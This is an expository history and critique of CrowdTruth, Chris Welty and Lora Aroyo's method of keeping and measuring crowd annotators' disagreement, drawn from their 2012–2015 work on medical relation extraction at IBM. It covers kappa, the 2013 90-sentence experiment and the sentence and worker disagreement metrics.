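# How Chris Welty and Lora Aroyo Developed CrowdTruth from Relation Extraction Annotation

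## The annotation problem at IBM, up to 2012

CrowdTruth is a method for collecting human-labelled data, the examples used to train and test machine-learning systems. Many people label the same item, and the researchers keep and measure the labellers' disagreement, whereas the older practice is to look for one correct label. Chris Welty and Lora Aroyo developed the method in 2012 and 2013, when they needed training data for software that extracts medical relations and events from text. In their early papers, they wrote the name as two words, Crowd Truth.

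Welty is an American computer scientist who came to the annotation problem from work on ontologies, which are formal inventories of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Around 2000, Welty and Nicola Guarino worked on OntoClean, a method for checking ontologies. At IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights, New York, Welty worked on Watson, the company's question-answering system. Aroyo, then at VU University Amsterdam, worked on user modelling (software that adapts to the person using it) and on digital collections of cultural heritage. Part of that research dealt with the tags that ordinary people attach to videos and how little those tags overlap with the terms professionals use.

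### Relations and gold standards

Relation extraction is the task of deciding which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence states between two marked terms. Developers choose the list of relations in advance, and an earlier step finds the terms. In 2013 that earlier step worked fairly well, but relation extraction did not. In *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, Aroyo and Welty (2013) reported that systems for detecting people, places and organizations scored above 0.8 on the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Relation extractors rarely scored above 0.5 on new text, partly because writers can word one relation in many ways and use the same wording for several relations. Aroyo and Welty thought that human annotators disagree for much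 the same reasons.

Developers need a gold standard, also called ground truth, to train and score a relation extractor. It consists of sentences that people have labelled, and those labels are then treated as correct. Mistakes in the gold standard are hard to notice from the scores, because a system loses a point when its answer for a mislabelled sentence is better than the annotators' label.

Most sentences in a medical article state none of the relations a team cares about, so the team also needs a way to find candidate sentences. The usual shortcut is distant supervision, which starts from a knowledge base that records pairs of medical terms and the relation between them, in this case the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). A program then selects every sentence that mentions both terms of a known pair, on the guess that the sentence states the recorded relation, called the seed relation.

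The guess is often wrong. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives two example sentences that mention both antibiotics and typhus, so a search for that pair would return both. One calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The other says that during World War II, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered. A distant-supervision program cannot tell whether the sentence states this, so a person has to read the candidate sentences.

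### What kappa measures

There is no answer key against which to check the readers, so the custom is to check them against one another. The standard score for this is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It takes the share of items on which two annotators agree and corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

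Suppose two annotators each answer yes to half of 100 sentences. If they answered at random, they would both say yes to about 25 sentences and both say no to about 25, so chance agreement is 0.5. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction lowers kappa more when one answer is common, even if the annotators agree just as often. If each annotator says yes to 90 of the 100 sentences and they still agree on 80, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa drops to about −0.11.

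Kappa is one number for a whole set of labels. In the first example, the score is 0.6 whether the 20 disputes come from unclear sentences or slips of attention. The score can also rise without anyone reading any better. If the team adds a rule that settles ten of the disputed sentences, five as yes and five as no, agreement rises to 90 and kappa to 0.8, even though those ten sentences are as unclear as before.

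Teams also tend to compute the agreement score on a small part of their data. Aroyo and Welty wrote in 2015 that a single annotator sees most examples, often more than 90 percent, and only the rest go to every annotator to measure agreement. So for most of the gold standard, nobody knows whether a second annotator would have chosen differently.

### Agreement by rule

Annotation teams usually reach an acceptable kappa by repeating a cycle, as Aroyo and Welty had done in more than one domain. The experts start with a rough idea of each relation and label a few documents separately. They compare labels and argue over the ones that differ, then write more precise instructions that would have prevented those differences. When they label again, new differences turn up. The process can take as long as a year and many person-weeks of expert effort.

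The clearest figures come from IBM's own medical task. Each expert saw a sentence with two marked terms and a seed relation from UMLS, one of five used in the task, and answered yes or no to whether the relation held in that sentence. Aroyo and Welty reported in 2013 that getting kappa above .60 took eight months and ten pages of instructions. If the yes and no answers were about evenly split, a kappa of .60 means that two experts differed on one sentence in five, as in the first worked example above. Aroyo and Welty do not give the kappa from the start of the eight months, so it is impossible to say how much the instructions improved agreement.

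Welty and Aroyo describe months in which experts "argued vehemently" for their own readings, the guidelines became more brittle with each new example, and the compromises sometimes satisfied nobody. Even the medical experts had no settled way to interpret weaker UMLS relations such as "may-treat" and "may-prevent".

The yes-or-no format also caused problems. Experts who saw the seed relation tended to accept it even where the sentence did not express it. Experts also read their own knowledge into sentences. One sentence in the 2015 article credits a physician with being the first to identify "the relationship" between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, the joint disease that hemophilia brings on. Medical experts marked it as stating that hemophilia causes the arthropathy, which they knew to be true, although the sentence does not specify the kind of relationship. The format also hid most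 disagreement, because an annotator who thought that another relation fitted better could only answer no.

The example Aroyo and Welty returned to most comes from outside IBM. Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) was a US evaluation program for software of this kind, and its 2002 guidelines for relations took more than a year to write. They include a rule that "geographic relations are assumed to be static". Under this rule, annotators must mark the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as expressing that Lewinsky is located in the nation's capital, even though on one clear reading she is somewhere else.

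The rule has some merit, since a team that wants consistent labels has to settle awkward cases somehow, and people can at least follow an instruction to ignore time. Lewinsky had presumably been in Washington, and on a static view that may be enough. But a system trained on the label receives a sentence about leaving a place as a positive example of being there, with the same weight as "she lives in Washington". The data doesn't record that readers balked at the label. Two annotators who obey the rule will agree perfectly, so a team that uses kappa to measure quality will rate their labels highly.

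Aroyo and Welty collected other cases. One set of guidelines, for labelling how certain a writer is about an event, tells annotators to mark "Mary will meet the president tomorrow" as something the writer firmly believes, and rules out the label "intends". The guidelines concede that other interpretations are arguable but tell annotators to follow the rule anyway. In some studies of emotion in speech, researchers required annotators who disagreed to reach a consensus, which raised kappa above .9. Aroyo and Welty doubted that such forced consensus achieves anything meaningful.

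These well-chosen anecdotes come from two people who had grown tired of the process, and they include no count of how many labels, in ACE or elsewhere, rest on a forced choice. They show that high agreement can come from a rule, but not how often it does, or whether the disagreement the rule removed came from the sentences, badly drawn relations, or annotators' mistakes. Aroyo and Welty thought the language was the more likely cause. They had noticed that annotators who disagreed about a relation still understood the article the same way, and that people "live with the vagueness" quite comfortably. In 2012 this was still an impression, unsupported by measurement.

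### Which Watson

It is tempting to call all this a lesson of Watson, the system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. That would be loose. Aroyo and Welty wrote in 2013 that the work began in the Machine Reading program of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The program's goal was software that turns ordinary text into formal knowledge, and one of its experiments tested how well systems could extract attacks, injuries, killings and bombings. Watson came in by way of medicine. After the *Jeopardy!* match IBM set about adapting the system to that field, and the medical relation task belonged to this later effort. "Watson-era" is a fair description if it means those years at IBM and that adaptation. Aroyo and Welty trace the idea to arguments among human annotators, and they give the quiz-show system no part in it. (The "Watson" in Welty's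 address on the papers is no help either: the research center carries the name of Thomas J. Watson, who ran IBM for decades.)

The work on events and the work on medical relations took place close together in time. *Domain-Independent Quality Measures for Crowd Truth Disagreement* (Inel, Aroyo and colleagues, 2013) assigns the event work to the Machine Reading program and the medical relations to a project called Crowd-Watson. It also describes the experiments as starting with medicine and later moving to events, although Welty and Aroyo had first proposed the idea in print for events.

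Disagreement may be more natural in annotating events. An annotator has to decide whether a phrase names an event at all, and then what kind of event it is, where and when it happened, and who took part. Each answer can be more or less specific. For place, the Machine Reading guidelines allowed only the country, even where the text named somewhere as exact as the Pentagon. A more basic difficulty is deciding how many events a text describes. *On Event Individuation for Document-Level Information Extraction* (2022) discusses a news document from an older test collection that might describe one bombing or two. People reannotated existing data for the study, and the results suggest that even experts with guidelines may disagree on such counts. This later, independent work supports the complaint about events but does not address the remedy.

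### Disagreement as data

Aroyo and Welty acknowledged a precursor to their remedy. Timothy Chklovski and Rada Mihalcea worked on identifying word senses, such as whether "bank" in a given sentence means a company, a building or the side of a river. Researchers traditionally hired lexicographers to label examples. In *Building a Sense Tagged Corpus with Open Mind Word Expert* (2002), Chklovski and Mihalcea presented a website that collected labels from the general public instead. They expected it to produce a large volume of good training data at a much lower cost.

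Their 2003 paper, *Exploiting Agreement and Disagreement of Human Annotators for Word Sense Disambiguation*, used the disagreements between annotators. As Aroyo and Welty describe it, Chklovski and Mihalcea built a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each pair of senses, how often one annotator chose the first and another chose the second for the same item. They used the table to group similar senses. For the word "bank", if annotators often confuse the company with the building but never confuse either with the riverside, the first two senses are similar and the third is different.

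So by 2003 there was already a published case in which lay annotators' disagreement carried usable information. However, a confusion matrix pools all the sentences, so it shows which senses are easily confused but not which sentences are unclear. Aroyo and Welty adopted the matrix and the clusters for relations, and considered a scheme for classifying kinds of disagreement their own addition. Nobody had yet tested whether any of this would carry over from word senses to relations.

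Welty and Aroyo (2012) made the proposal in *Harnessing Disagreement for Event Semantics*, a ten-page paper for a workshop on events and the Semantic Web, the effort to put data on the web in a form that machines can interpret. The extended deadline in the call for papers was 7 August (van Erp, 2012), so they had presumably written the paper by late summer. van Erp, Hollink and colleagues (2012) put the proceedings online on 19 September, and the workshop met in Boston on 12 November.

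The 2012 paper was inspired by the similarity between crowdsourced tagging and the annotation of text for ground truth, according to its abstract, which Aroyo (2013) later posted to an online repository. Aroyo had co-authored a 2011 study of Waisda?, a game in which lay players tag videos. The study found that only 14% of the players' tags appeared in the vocabulary that professional video annotators use. The other 86% may describe things the professionals had no term for, an explanation at least as plausible as error. The 2012 paper takes the same attitude to text annotation and proposes a framework for capturing disagreement between annotators and analyzing what kind of disagreement it is.

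Welty and Aroyo expected their proposal to produce a new way of measuring performance against ground truth and a new set of features for learning. If annotators split six to four between two readings of a sentence, a system that gave the minority reading could still receive some credit. An event extractor could also learn from how annotators had divided over a sentence, as well as from its words. Both results were still only expectations in 2012. The proposal also assumed that annotators disagree more over unclear sentences than over clear ones, which could only be checked with data. If they disagree mostly because some of them are careless, a framework that preserves disagreement will also preserve their mistakes.

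A trial on events followed in 2013, when Inel and colleagues took 50 sentences from *The New York Times*, dropped the short ones, and used software to mark 205 words and phrases in the remaining 37 as possible events. They gave 70 of these to paid workers recruited online. The medical work was further along by then. Aroyo had given a talk in Amsterdam on 29 October 2012, two weeks before the Boston workshop, titled "Crowdsourcing for NLP Ground Truth Data (in the medical domain)". She and Welty had tried giving the relation task to people with no medical training because it was expensive to write guidelines and find medical experts willing to follow them.

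## The 2013 experiment with medical sentences

Aroyo and Welty presented the experiment at the 2013 Web Science conference in their paper *Crowd Truth*. IBM had already issued a version of the paper on 23 April as Research Report RC25371, *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*. The set-up and figures given here come from the IBM report, and the conference text differed in places. *Measuring Crowd Truth*, by Soberón, Aroyo and colleagues (2013), credits the conference paper with first defining the measures for spotting bad workers. The April report omits these measures as beyond its scope.

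### The task

The sentences came from Wikipedia articles in the category "Medicine" and its subcategories. Aroyo and Welty picked them by distant supervision, choosing sentences that contained terms already known to be related. A sentence with two such pairs of terms became two tasks. For example, one sentence describes methylergometrine as a smooth muscle agonist that doctors use "to prevent or control excessive bleeding". It became one task pairing the drug with bleeding and another pairing it with "smooth muscle agonist", its drug class.

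Workers on CrowdFlower, a platform for small paid jobs, saw a sentence with two terms highlighted, above a list of relations. The final design listed twelve relations. Workers ticked every relation they thought the sentence stated between the terms. They could also choose NONE if the sentence did not relate the terms, or OTHER if it related them in a way not on the list.

The workers did not see the seed relation, which had biased IBM's experts. Aroyo and Welty compared the crowd's most popular answer with the seed afterwards, but did not report how often the two matched. That figure would have given some idea of how often distant supervision is correct.

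Workers also had to mark the words in the sentence that had led to their answer. Soberón and colleagues explain that this was a check on the workers. Someone who enters random characters, or gives the same words for every sentence, is probably not reading the sentences. The extra step took time and money, and the method can work without it.

Most workers presumably did not know whether methylergometrine stops bleeding and had to rely on the rest of the sentence. Aroyo and Welty did not measure the workers' medical knowledge, but thought it was obviously limited, since nearly every sentence contained a specialist term and the workers answered too quickly to be looking things up. By 2015 they considered this lack of expertise an advantage, because lay readers were less likely than experts to read their own knowledge into a sentence.

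### The pilot

The main run followed a series of small trials. In one, 30 workers labelled each of 20 sentences, and two experts trained in annotation labelled the same sentences under the same instructions. The list of relations was longer at this stage because many appeared in three forms, such as "treats", "treated-by" and "may-treat".

The two experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. The crowd's annotations covered 81% of the experts' annotations, and the crowd's most popular choice covered 85% of the cases where the experts agreed. Where the experts disagreed, the crowd covered 68% of their choices. Aroyo and Welty wrote that they "gained confidence that the crowd could replace the experts".

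The 30% isn't comparable with the kappa of .60 from the yes-or-no task, because these experts chose from a long list full of near-duplicates. If one ticked "treats" and the other "may-treat", they presumably counted as disagreeing. Aroyo and Welty don't define "covered" in the 81% figure, but it seems to mean that at least one worker picked the expert's relation. With thirty people ticking as many boxes as they liked, someone would often pick it by luck, so the 81% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 85% is better evidence, since a relation counted only if it was the workers' top choice.

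In their 2015 article, Aroyo and Welty give higher figures for what looks like the same trial, with 91% instead of 81% and 95% instead of 85%. Both accounts describe 30 workers per sentence and experts who agreed on 30% of the sentences. Aroyo and Welty don't mention the earlier numbers or explain the change.

The 2015 figures may reflect a rerun of the experiment. Most of the expert annotations that the crowd missed in the pilot concerned diagnosis and cause. Aroyo and Welty repeated the experiment with definitions added, and reported in 2013 that the crowd's answers now agreed with the experts'. If they kept the experts' old labels and replaced only the crowd's, coverage would rise and the 30% would stay the same, as in the 2015 figures. This is a guess, and a copying error is also possible, although someone would have had to make it twice.

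Thirty percent of 20 sentences is six, and neither 85% nor 95% of six is a whole number. Those percentages must be based on something other than sentences, perhaps single annotations, or on several trials combined. The 2013 figures are safer to quote because the April report at least describes the trial they came from.

### Why fifteen workers

Because hiring 30 workers per sentence is expensive, Aroyo and Welty tested whether fewer would be enough. They gave the same 30 sentences to groups of 10, 20 and 30 workers, added up the votes for each relation across all the sentences, and compared the totals. They reported that the relative totals looked the same with 20 workers as with 30, but different with 10. In further trials, they found that 15 was the fewest workers that gave stable relative totals, and that using as many as 50 did not change them. They thought this minimum very likely depended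 on the set of relations, but did not investigate.

This comparison shows only that the totals for each relation settle down by 15 workers. The method depends on how votes spread within a single sentence, and adding up 30 sentences smooths that out. Suppose half of all possible workers would choose "treats" for some sentence. A random group of 15 would give it between five and ten votes almost 90% of the time. So if one sentence gets six votes for "treats" and another gets nine, the difference may well be due to chance.

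In *Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty later made the check sentence by sentence, on 902 sentences from medical abstracts. They measured how much each additional worker changed a sentence's vote counts. The counts were stable after ten workers. Some of this stability is automatic, because each new worker makes up a smaller share of the total. But the quality of the labels also levelled off at about ten workers, which suggests that fifteen were enough.

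### Disagreement removed by design

Aroyo and Welty wrote that they wanted to allow the maximum disagreement, but in practice they wanted only disagreement that came "from vagueness and ambiguity in language, not from misunderstanding the task". A split vote looks the same whatever its cause, so they had to decide the cause case by case. Several of their decisions removed disagreement before the final run.

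The biggest source of disagreement in the early trials was the choice between a relation and its inverse, and individual workers often ticked both. This disagreement was uninformative about the sentence, because anyone who reads that penicillin treats an infection can correctly tick either "treats" or "treated-by". New instructions helped only slightly, so Aroyo and Welty dropped the inverses and stopped indicating the order of the terms. As a result, the annotations no longer showed which term was the cause, which a system that learns about causes needs. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2015) brought direction back in *CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity* as a separate crowd task, one of two they added to correct the workers' most common errors.

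Aroyo and Welty also removed the "may" relations, because workers kept splitting between "treats" and "may-treat". This disagreement is harder to attribute to misunderstanding, since these relations had puzzled the medical experts too. Aroyo and Welty hypothesized that disagreement can indicate vagueness in a relation as well as in a sentence, and here it arguably exposed a bad category.

Lay workers did not understand "diagnoses" in its formal medical sense, in which a drug or test diagnoses a disease when doctors use it to confirm the disease. Aroyo and Welty discovered this by examining the cases where the crowd had missed the experts' answers. They gave every relation a short definition and an example, and kept the general instructions to two sentences, compared with ten pages for the experts.

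A disagreement that disappears when an instruction is added was not necessarily about the task. The ACE rule about static geography also removed disagreement, and Aroyo and Welty objected to it. A definition of "diagnoses" clarifies the question for workers, while the ACE rule requires annotators to set aside a reading they may hold. Someone has to judge which kind a given instruction is. In the "diagnoses" case, the experts' answers served as the standard, even though the project doubted whether experts should be the standard.

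For the final run they also added four relations, SIDE EFFECT, ASSOCIATED WITH, PART OF and IS A, partly to reduce the use of OTHER and partly "to increase the space for disagreement". They acknowledged that the choice of relations affected the results in ways that were difficult to quantify. The overall level of disagreement in the data therefore depends partly on their choices. Differences between sentences are more trustworthy, because workers in the final run chose from the same list for every sentence.

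### The final run

The batch design was also based on earlier trials. A batch of 140 sentences ran for about two weeks and never finished. Two batches of 51 sentences, all with "treats" as their seed relation, took about a week each and risked more spam because workers soon noticed that the sentences were all of one kind. The final run therefore used three batches of 30 sentences, each with a mix of eight seed relations, and 15 workers per sentence. In most of the experiments, a worker could label at most ten sentences in a batch, and under that limit a batch of 30 needs at least 45 workers.

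After removing workers who consistently disagreed with the others, Aroyo and Welty had 90 labelled sentences from the crowd. Two expert annotators did the same task, and two different experts then judged the results. For each sentence, the judges decided whether the most popular relation was the best reading (TOP) and whether the popular relations came in the right order (RANK). They also decided whether each of the twelve relations was a reasonable reading of the sentence. The crowd scored a point for each reasonable relation that at least one worker had chosen, and for each unreasonable relation that no worker had chosen. The same rule applied to the two expert annotators.

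For the methylergometrine sentence, for example, eight workers chose TREATS and five chose PREVENTS, and the judges accepted both. Six more votes went to CAUSES, LOCATION, DIAGNOSE and SYMPTOM, all of which the judges rejected. The judges also thought that ASSOCIATED WITH applied, as it does to most related terms, but no worker had chosen it. The crowd was right not to choose the other five relations, so it scored seven points out of twelve. TREATS counted as a good top choice, but the ranking failed because the sentence expresses PREVENTS just as clearly.

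The scoring rule gives a point for every relation that is absent from a sentence and left unticked. Most relations are absent from most sentences, so a blank answer sheet would have scored nine. The rule also lowers a large group's score for a single stray click. Accuracy on this scale is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and the scores of fifteen people and two people are not quite comparable.

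| Relation | Example shown to workers | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREATS | penicillin treats infection | .81 | .88 |
| PREVENTS | vitamin C prevents influenza | .88 | .84 |
| DIAGNOSE | RINNE test is used to diagnose hearing loss | .72 | .89 |
| CAUSES | fever induces dizziness | .69 | .70 |
| LOCATION | leukemia is found in the circulatory system | .83 | .79 |
| SYMPTOM | pain is a symptom of a broken arm | .63 | .79 |
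| MANIFESTATION | abdominal distention is a manifestation of liver failure | .77 | .71 |
| CONTRAINDICATES | patients with obesity should avoid using danazol | .92 | .93 |
| ASSOCIATED WITH | patients who smoke often have yellow teeth | .87 | .31 |
| SIDE EFFECT | use of antidepressants causes dryness in the eyes | .92 | .88 |
| IS A | migraine is a kind of headache | .82 | .88 |
| PART OF | the left ventricle is part of the heart | .86 | .93 |
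| Average of the twelve | | .81 | .79 |
| RANK | | .73 | .98 |
| TOP | | .74 | 1.00 |

The crowd scored higher on average, .81 to .79, and Aroyo and Welty concluded that it had reproduced the range of reasonable readings better than the experts had. The crowd's lead depends on one relation, ASSOCIATED WITH. Without it, the averages are about .80 for the crowd and .84 for the experts, who scored higher on seven of the other eleven relations and lower on four.

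ASSOCIATED WITH is also an odd relation for the crowd to do better than the experts on. It was one of the four relations added late, and it is so general that the judges expected it to overlap with most of the others. An expert who has ticked CAUSES may see no point in also ticking ASSOCIATED WITH, but at least one of fifteen workers usually will. So the experts did miss readings that the judges considered reasonable, as Aroyo and Welty say, but mostly the least informative ones on the list.

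The experts' lead is widest on DIAGNOSE, .89 to .72. This is the relation that lay workers had misread in the pilot, so the new definition may not have cleared up the confusion.

The April report also claims that a relation chosen by at least one worker is a reasonable reading 81% of the time. If this is the .81 from the table, it is a misreading, because that figure also includes the points for relations that nobody chose. In the methylergometrine example, workers chose six relations, and the judges accepted two.

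The experts were much better than the crowd at choosing the single best answer. The judges accepted the experts' top choice in every sentence but the crowd's in only 74%, so the crowd's top choice was not the best reading in about 23 of the 90 sentences. Aroyo and Welty reply that it was unreasonable only where a term appeared twice in the sentence. One such sentence calls *Staphylococcus aureus* a cause of pneumonia and then calls a streptococcus a cause of pneumonia in newborns. The highlighted terms were the streptococcus and the first "pneumonia". Twelve of fifteen workers chose CAUSES, and the judges marked it wrong because the sentence ties the streptococcus to the second "pneumonia". Aroyo and Welty rightly describe this as harsh. Still, anyone who wanted one label per sentence would have done better with the two experts.

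### Disagreement and ambiguity

None of these scores measures whether workers disagree more over ambiguous sentences, which was the hypothesis. Aroyo and Welty end the April report by stating that disagreement is "strongly correlated with ambiguity in language", but they give no coefficient, and it is not clear what data they could have used to calculate one. The judges marked which readings of a sentence were reasonable, and the report describes no separate rating of how ambiguous each sentence was. The number of reasonable readings per sentence could have served as a rough substitute to compare with the spread of the votes. However, it would not have been independent of those votes, because the judges could see them.

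The methylergometrine sentence fits the hypothesis, because it contains the phrase "prevent or control" and the workers split mainly between PREVENTS and TREATS. But six of the nineteen votes went to readings that the judges rejected, so nearly a third of the votes look like noise even in the report's showcase example.

The conference abstract of *Crowd Truth* is more cautious than the April abstract. In April, Aroyo and Welty challenged the idea of a single right answer "by demonstrating" that disagreement reflects ambiguity, and announced the first results validating their hypothesis. In the conference abstract, they do so "by observing" it and omit the sentence about validation. Later accounts are also cautious. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) recall that the sentences with high disagreement in the 90-sentence study "tended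 to be vague or ambiguous" on manual inspection, but again give no figure. A follow-up paper from late 2013, *Measuring crowd truth for medical relation extraction*, reports an F-measure of .87 for recognizing sentences that are useful for training. That is closer to a test, although a useful sentence is not necessarily an unambiguous one.

Some support came from outside the group. Li and colleagues, in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), had a crowd relabel sentences about drugs and diseases that experts had already annotated. Dumitrache and colleagues report that crowd agreement over 60 sentences varied in much the same way as expert agreement. So at least part of the disagreement comes from the sentences, or the questions about them, and not from the workers' lack of expertise. One of the disputed sentences linked "anticoagulant" and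 "heparin" together to thromboembolism, and the guidelines did not cover what to do with "anticoagulant" alone. Workers' agreement on it was just under 50%, which reflected a real problem, though one that lay at least as much in the guidelines as in the wording of the sentence.

Aroyo and Welty also conceded that their approach "can be seen as self-promoting", because it widens the range of answers that count as correct. If both TREATS and PREVENTS are right for the methylergometrine sentence, a relation extractor that guesses is twice as likely to be right, and its precision and recall go up even though it is no better at extracting relations. They were discussing the evaluation of software, but the ASSOCIATED WITH row suggests that the same thing had happened with their human annotators. They answered that the labelled data would have to be tested by using it to train and evaluate relation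 extractors. They called their early experiments of that kind promising but gave no results.

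## Measuring disagreement: the metrics of 2013

To train a relation extractor on disagreement, a team has to turn the workers' votes into numbers. These numbers are useful only if they depend more on the sentence than on how careless the workers were. Soberón and colleagues published formulas for this in October 2013, extending those in the conference paper on the 90 sentences.

### The triangle of reference

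The formulas are based on the triangle of reference, a diagram from *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards's book on how language relates to thought. The triangle's corners are the sign, such as a word or an image; the referent, which is what the sign refers to; and the interpreter, who perceives the sign and tries to work out the referent. In the medical task, the sentence is the sign, the worker is the interpreter, and the relations on the list are the possible referents.

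Annotators may disagree because the sentence is unclear, like the one about antibiotics, DDT and typhus, because a worker is rushing, or because the relations are hard to tell apart. The 2015 article includes an example of the last kind, a sentence about patients with kidney failure in which gadolinium agents "show signs of" a fibrosis. Some annotators chose CAUSES and others chose SIDE EFFECT. These are different relations in UMLS, where a cause is strictly sufficient for its effect and a side effect is only a possible result of taking a drug. Aroyo and Welty found that most experts could not tell which of the two the sentence expressed.

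A single split vote does not show which corner is responsible, but a pattern across many votes might. If fifteen workers disagree about one sentence and agree on the next nine, the first sentence is probably unclear. If one worker disagrees with the others on all ten, that worker is the more likely cause. The metrics therefore combine votes across workers to score a sentence and across sentences to score a worker.

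### Scoring sentences and relations

Each worker's answer to a sentence becomes a list of fourteen numbers, one for each of the twelve relations plus NONE and OTHER. The list has a 1 for every option the worker ticked and a 0 everywhere else. Adding up these worker vectors gives the sentence vector, which is simply the vote count for each option:

sentence vector V(s) = sum of the worker vectors V(s, i) over all workers i

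The sentence-relation score compares the sentence vector with the unit vector R(r), which has a 1 for relation r and 0 for everything else. It uses the cosine, a standard measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With vote counts, which are never negative, it runs from 0 to 1:

sentence-relation score(s, r) = cos(V(s), R(r)) = votes for r / length of V(s)

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared votes. For the methylergometrine and bleeding sentence, the votes were TREATS 8, PREVENTS 5, CAUSES 2, LOCATION 2, DIAGNOSE 1 and SYMPTOM 1. Aroyo and Welty list no votes for NONE or OTHER, so both count as zero. The squares add up to 99, so the length is √99, or about 9.95. TREATS scores 8 / 9.95, or .80, and PREVENTS scores .50. CAUSES and LOCATION get .20 each, and DIAGNOSE and SYMPTOM get .10.

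According to both Soberón and colleagues and the 2015 article, the score can be viewed as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. Probabilities could add up to 1.91, as the six scores do, because a sentence can express two relations at once. But the squares of the scores always add up to 1, so a relation's score has to fall when another relation gains votes. TREATS and PREVENTS would each score .71 if every worker ticked both, and also if half the workers ticked only TREATS and the other half only PREVENTS. In the first case the workers all agree that the sentence expresses both relations, and in the second they are evenly divided. The score is better read as a measure of how far one relation dominates the votes.

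Sentence clarity is the highest sentence-relation score that a sentence receives:

sentence clarity(s) = maximum over r of sentence-relation score(s, r)

The methylergometrine sentence has a clarity of .80. Aroyo and Welty wanted to use clarity as a weight, so that an unclear sentence would count for less in training and a system would be penalized less for getting it wrong. Clarity is 1 when every vote goes to one relation and .27 when votes are spread equally over all fourteen options, so it never gets near 0. The 2015 article prints the votes for twenty sentences, and by this formula their clarity runs from about .62 to 1. The sentence with the lowest clarity got four votes for CAUSES, four for OTHER and three for ASSOCIATED WITH, so a score of .62 on this scale means that the crowd had no favorite.

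Relation clarity takes the maximum in the other direction, over all the sentences in the data:

relation clarity(r) = maximum over s of sentence-relation score(s, r)

A high clarity score means that at least one sentence expresses the relation clearly. In the twenty printed sentences, SYMPTOM reaches 1 because one sentence got thirteen votes for it and none for anything else, while MANIFESTATION never gets above .43. That fits Aroyo and Welty's complaint that they could not find examples of MANIFESTATION in medical texts, even though UMLS defines it precisely. They suspected that a system might not be able to learn relations with low clarity.

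One good sentence is enough to raise this score, however, so a low value may only mean that the sample lacks one. TREATS scores just .14 in the same twenty sentences, although it is not an obscure relation. Soberón and colleagues had too few examples of some relations to test the relation metrics, so they left that testing for later. The 2015 article adds relation similarity, the probability that a sentence annotated with one relation is also annotated with another. It defines a relation's ambiguity as its highest similarity to any other relation.

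### Scoring workers

The worker metrics exist mainly to find people whose answers should be thrown out. Worker-sentence similarity compares one worker's ticks with everyone else's votes on the same sentence. It subtracts the worker's own vector first, so that nobody gets credit for agreeing with themselves:

worker-sentence similarity(i, s) = cos(V(s) − V(s, i), V(s, i))

Worker-sentence disagreement then subtracts that similarity from the clarity of the sentence:

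worker-sentence disagreement(i, s) = sentence clarity(s) − worker-sentence similarity(i, s)

If a worker ticked only PREVENTS on the methylergometrine sentence, the remaining votes are 8 for TREATS, 4 for PREVENTS and the same six stray votes as before. The vector of these votes has length √90, so the similarity is 4 / 9.49, or .42, and the disagreement is .80 − .42, or .38. The published votes are totals, so the table shows scores for hypothetical workers.

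| Worker's ticks | Similarity to the rest | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| TREATS and PREVENTS | .90 | −.09 |
| TREATS only | .76 | .04 |
| PREVENTS only | .42 | .38 |
| CAUSES only | .10 | .70 |
| SYMPTOM only | .00 | .80 |

The conference paper had used the cosine alone, but Soberón and colleagues subtracted it from the sentence's clarity because the cosine alone treated workers unfairly on sentences with two popular readings. If eight workers tick only TREATS on a sentence and seven tick only PREVENTS, a PREVENTS worker has a similarity of .60 to the others, although nearly half the crowd chose the same relation. The sentence's clarity is also low, at .75, so the worker's disagreement is only .15. A lone dissenter on a sentence where the other fourteen workers all agree has a disagreement of almost 1.

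The correction helps less on the methylergometrine sentence. The expert judges thought it expressed PREVENTS just as clearly as TREATS, but the disagreement for the worker who chose PREVENTS is more than nine times that for the worker who chose TREATS. One such sentence has little effect if the worker's other answers are ordinary, because the filter averages disagreement over all the sentences a worker labelled.

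Worker-worker agreement ignores the crowd's total and compares people in pairs, over the sentences that both labelled:

worker-worker agreement(i, j) = relations that i and j both ticked / all relations that i ticked

Both counts cover the sentences that the two workers share. The measure is not symmetric. If one worker ticks only TREATS and another ticks both TREATS and PREVENTS, the first worker's agreement with the second is 1, but the second's agreement with the first is 0.5. Each worker's agreement is then averaged over all the other workers, with more weight given to pairs that share more sentences.

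The last worker metric is the average number of relations a worker ticks per sentence. Soberón and colleagues thought that workers who consistently tick several usually do not understand the task. This view is hard to reconcile with the instructions to tick every relation that applies. It also fits poorly with the table, where the worker who ticked both TREATS and PREVENTS agreed best with the crowd and gave the answer the judges accepted.

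### Removing workers who disagree

CrowdTruth treats disagreement as information, but it also removes workers for disagreeing. Soberón and colleagues justify this by assuming that many workers will choose plausible answers and few or none will choose implausible ones. A worker with an unusual but sensible reading should therefore have others who agree, while a worker who clicks at random should not.

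Aroyo and Welty describe three safeguards in the 2015 article. They set aside the least clear sentences before scoring workers, so that no one gets a lower score for being given many of them. They look for workers who disagree consistently over many sentences. They also check whether dissenters agree with each other, since a group that departs from the majority in the same way might share a culture or an education.

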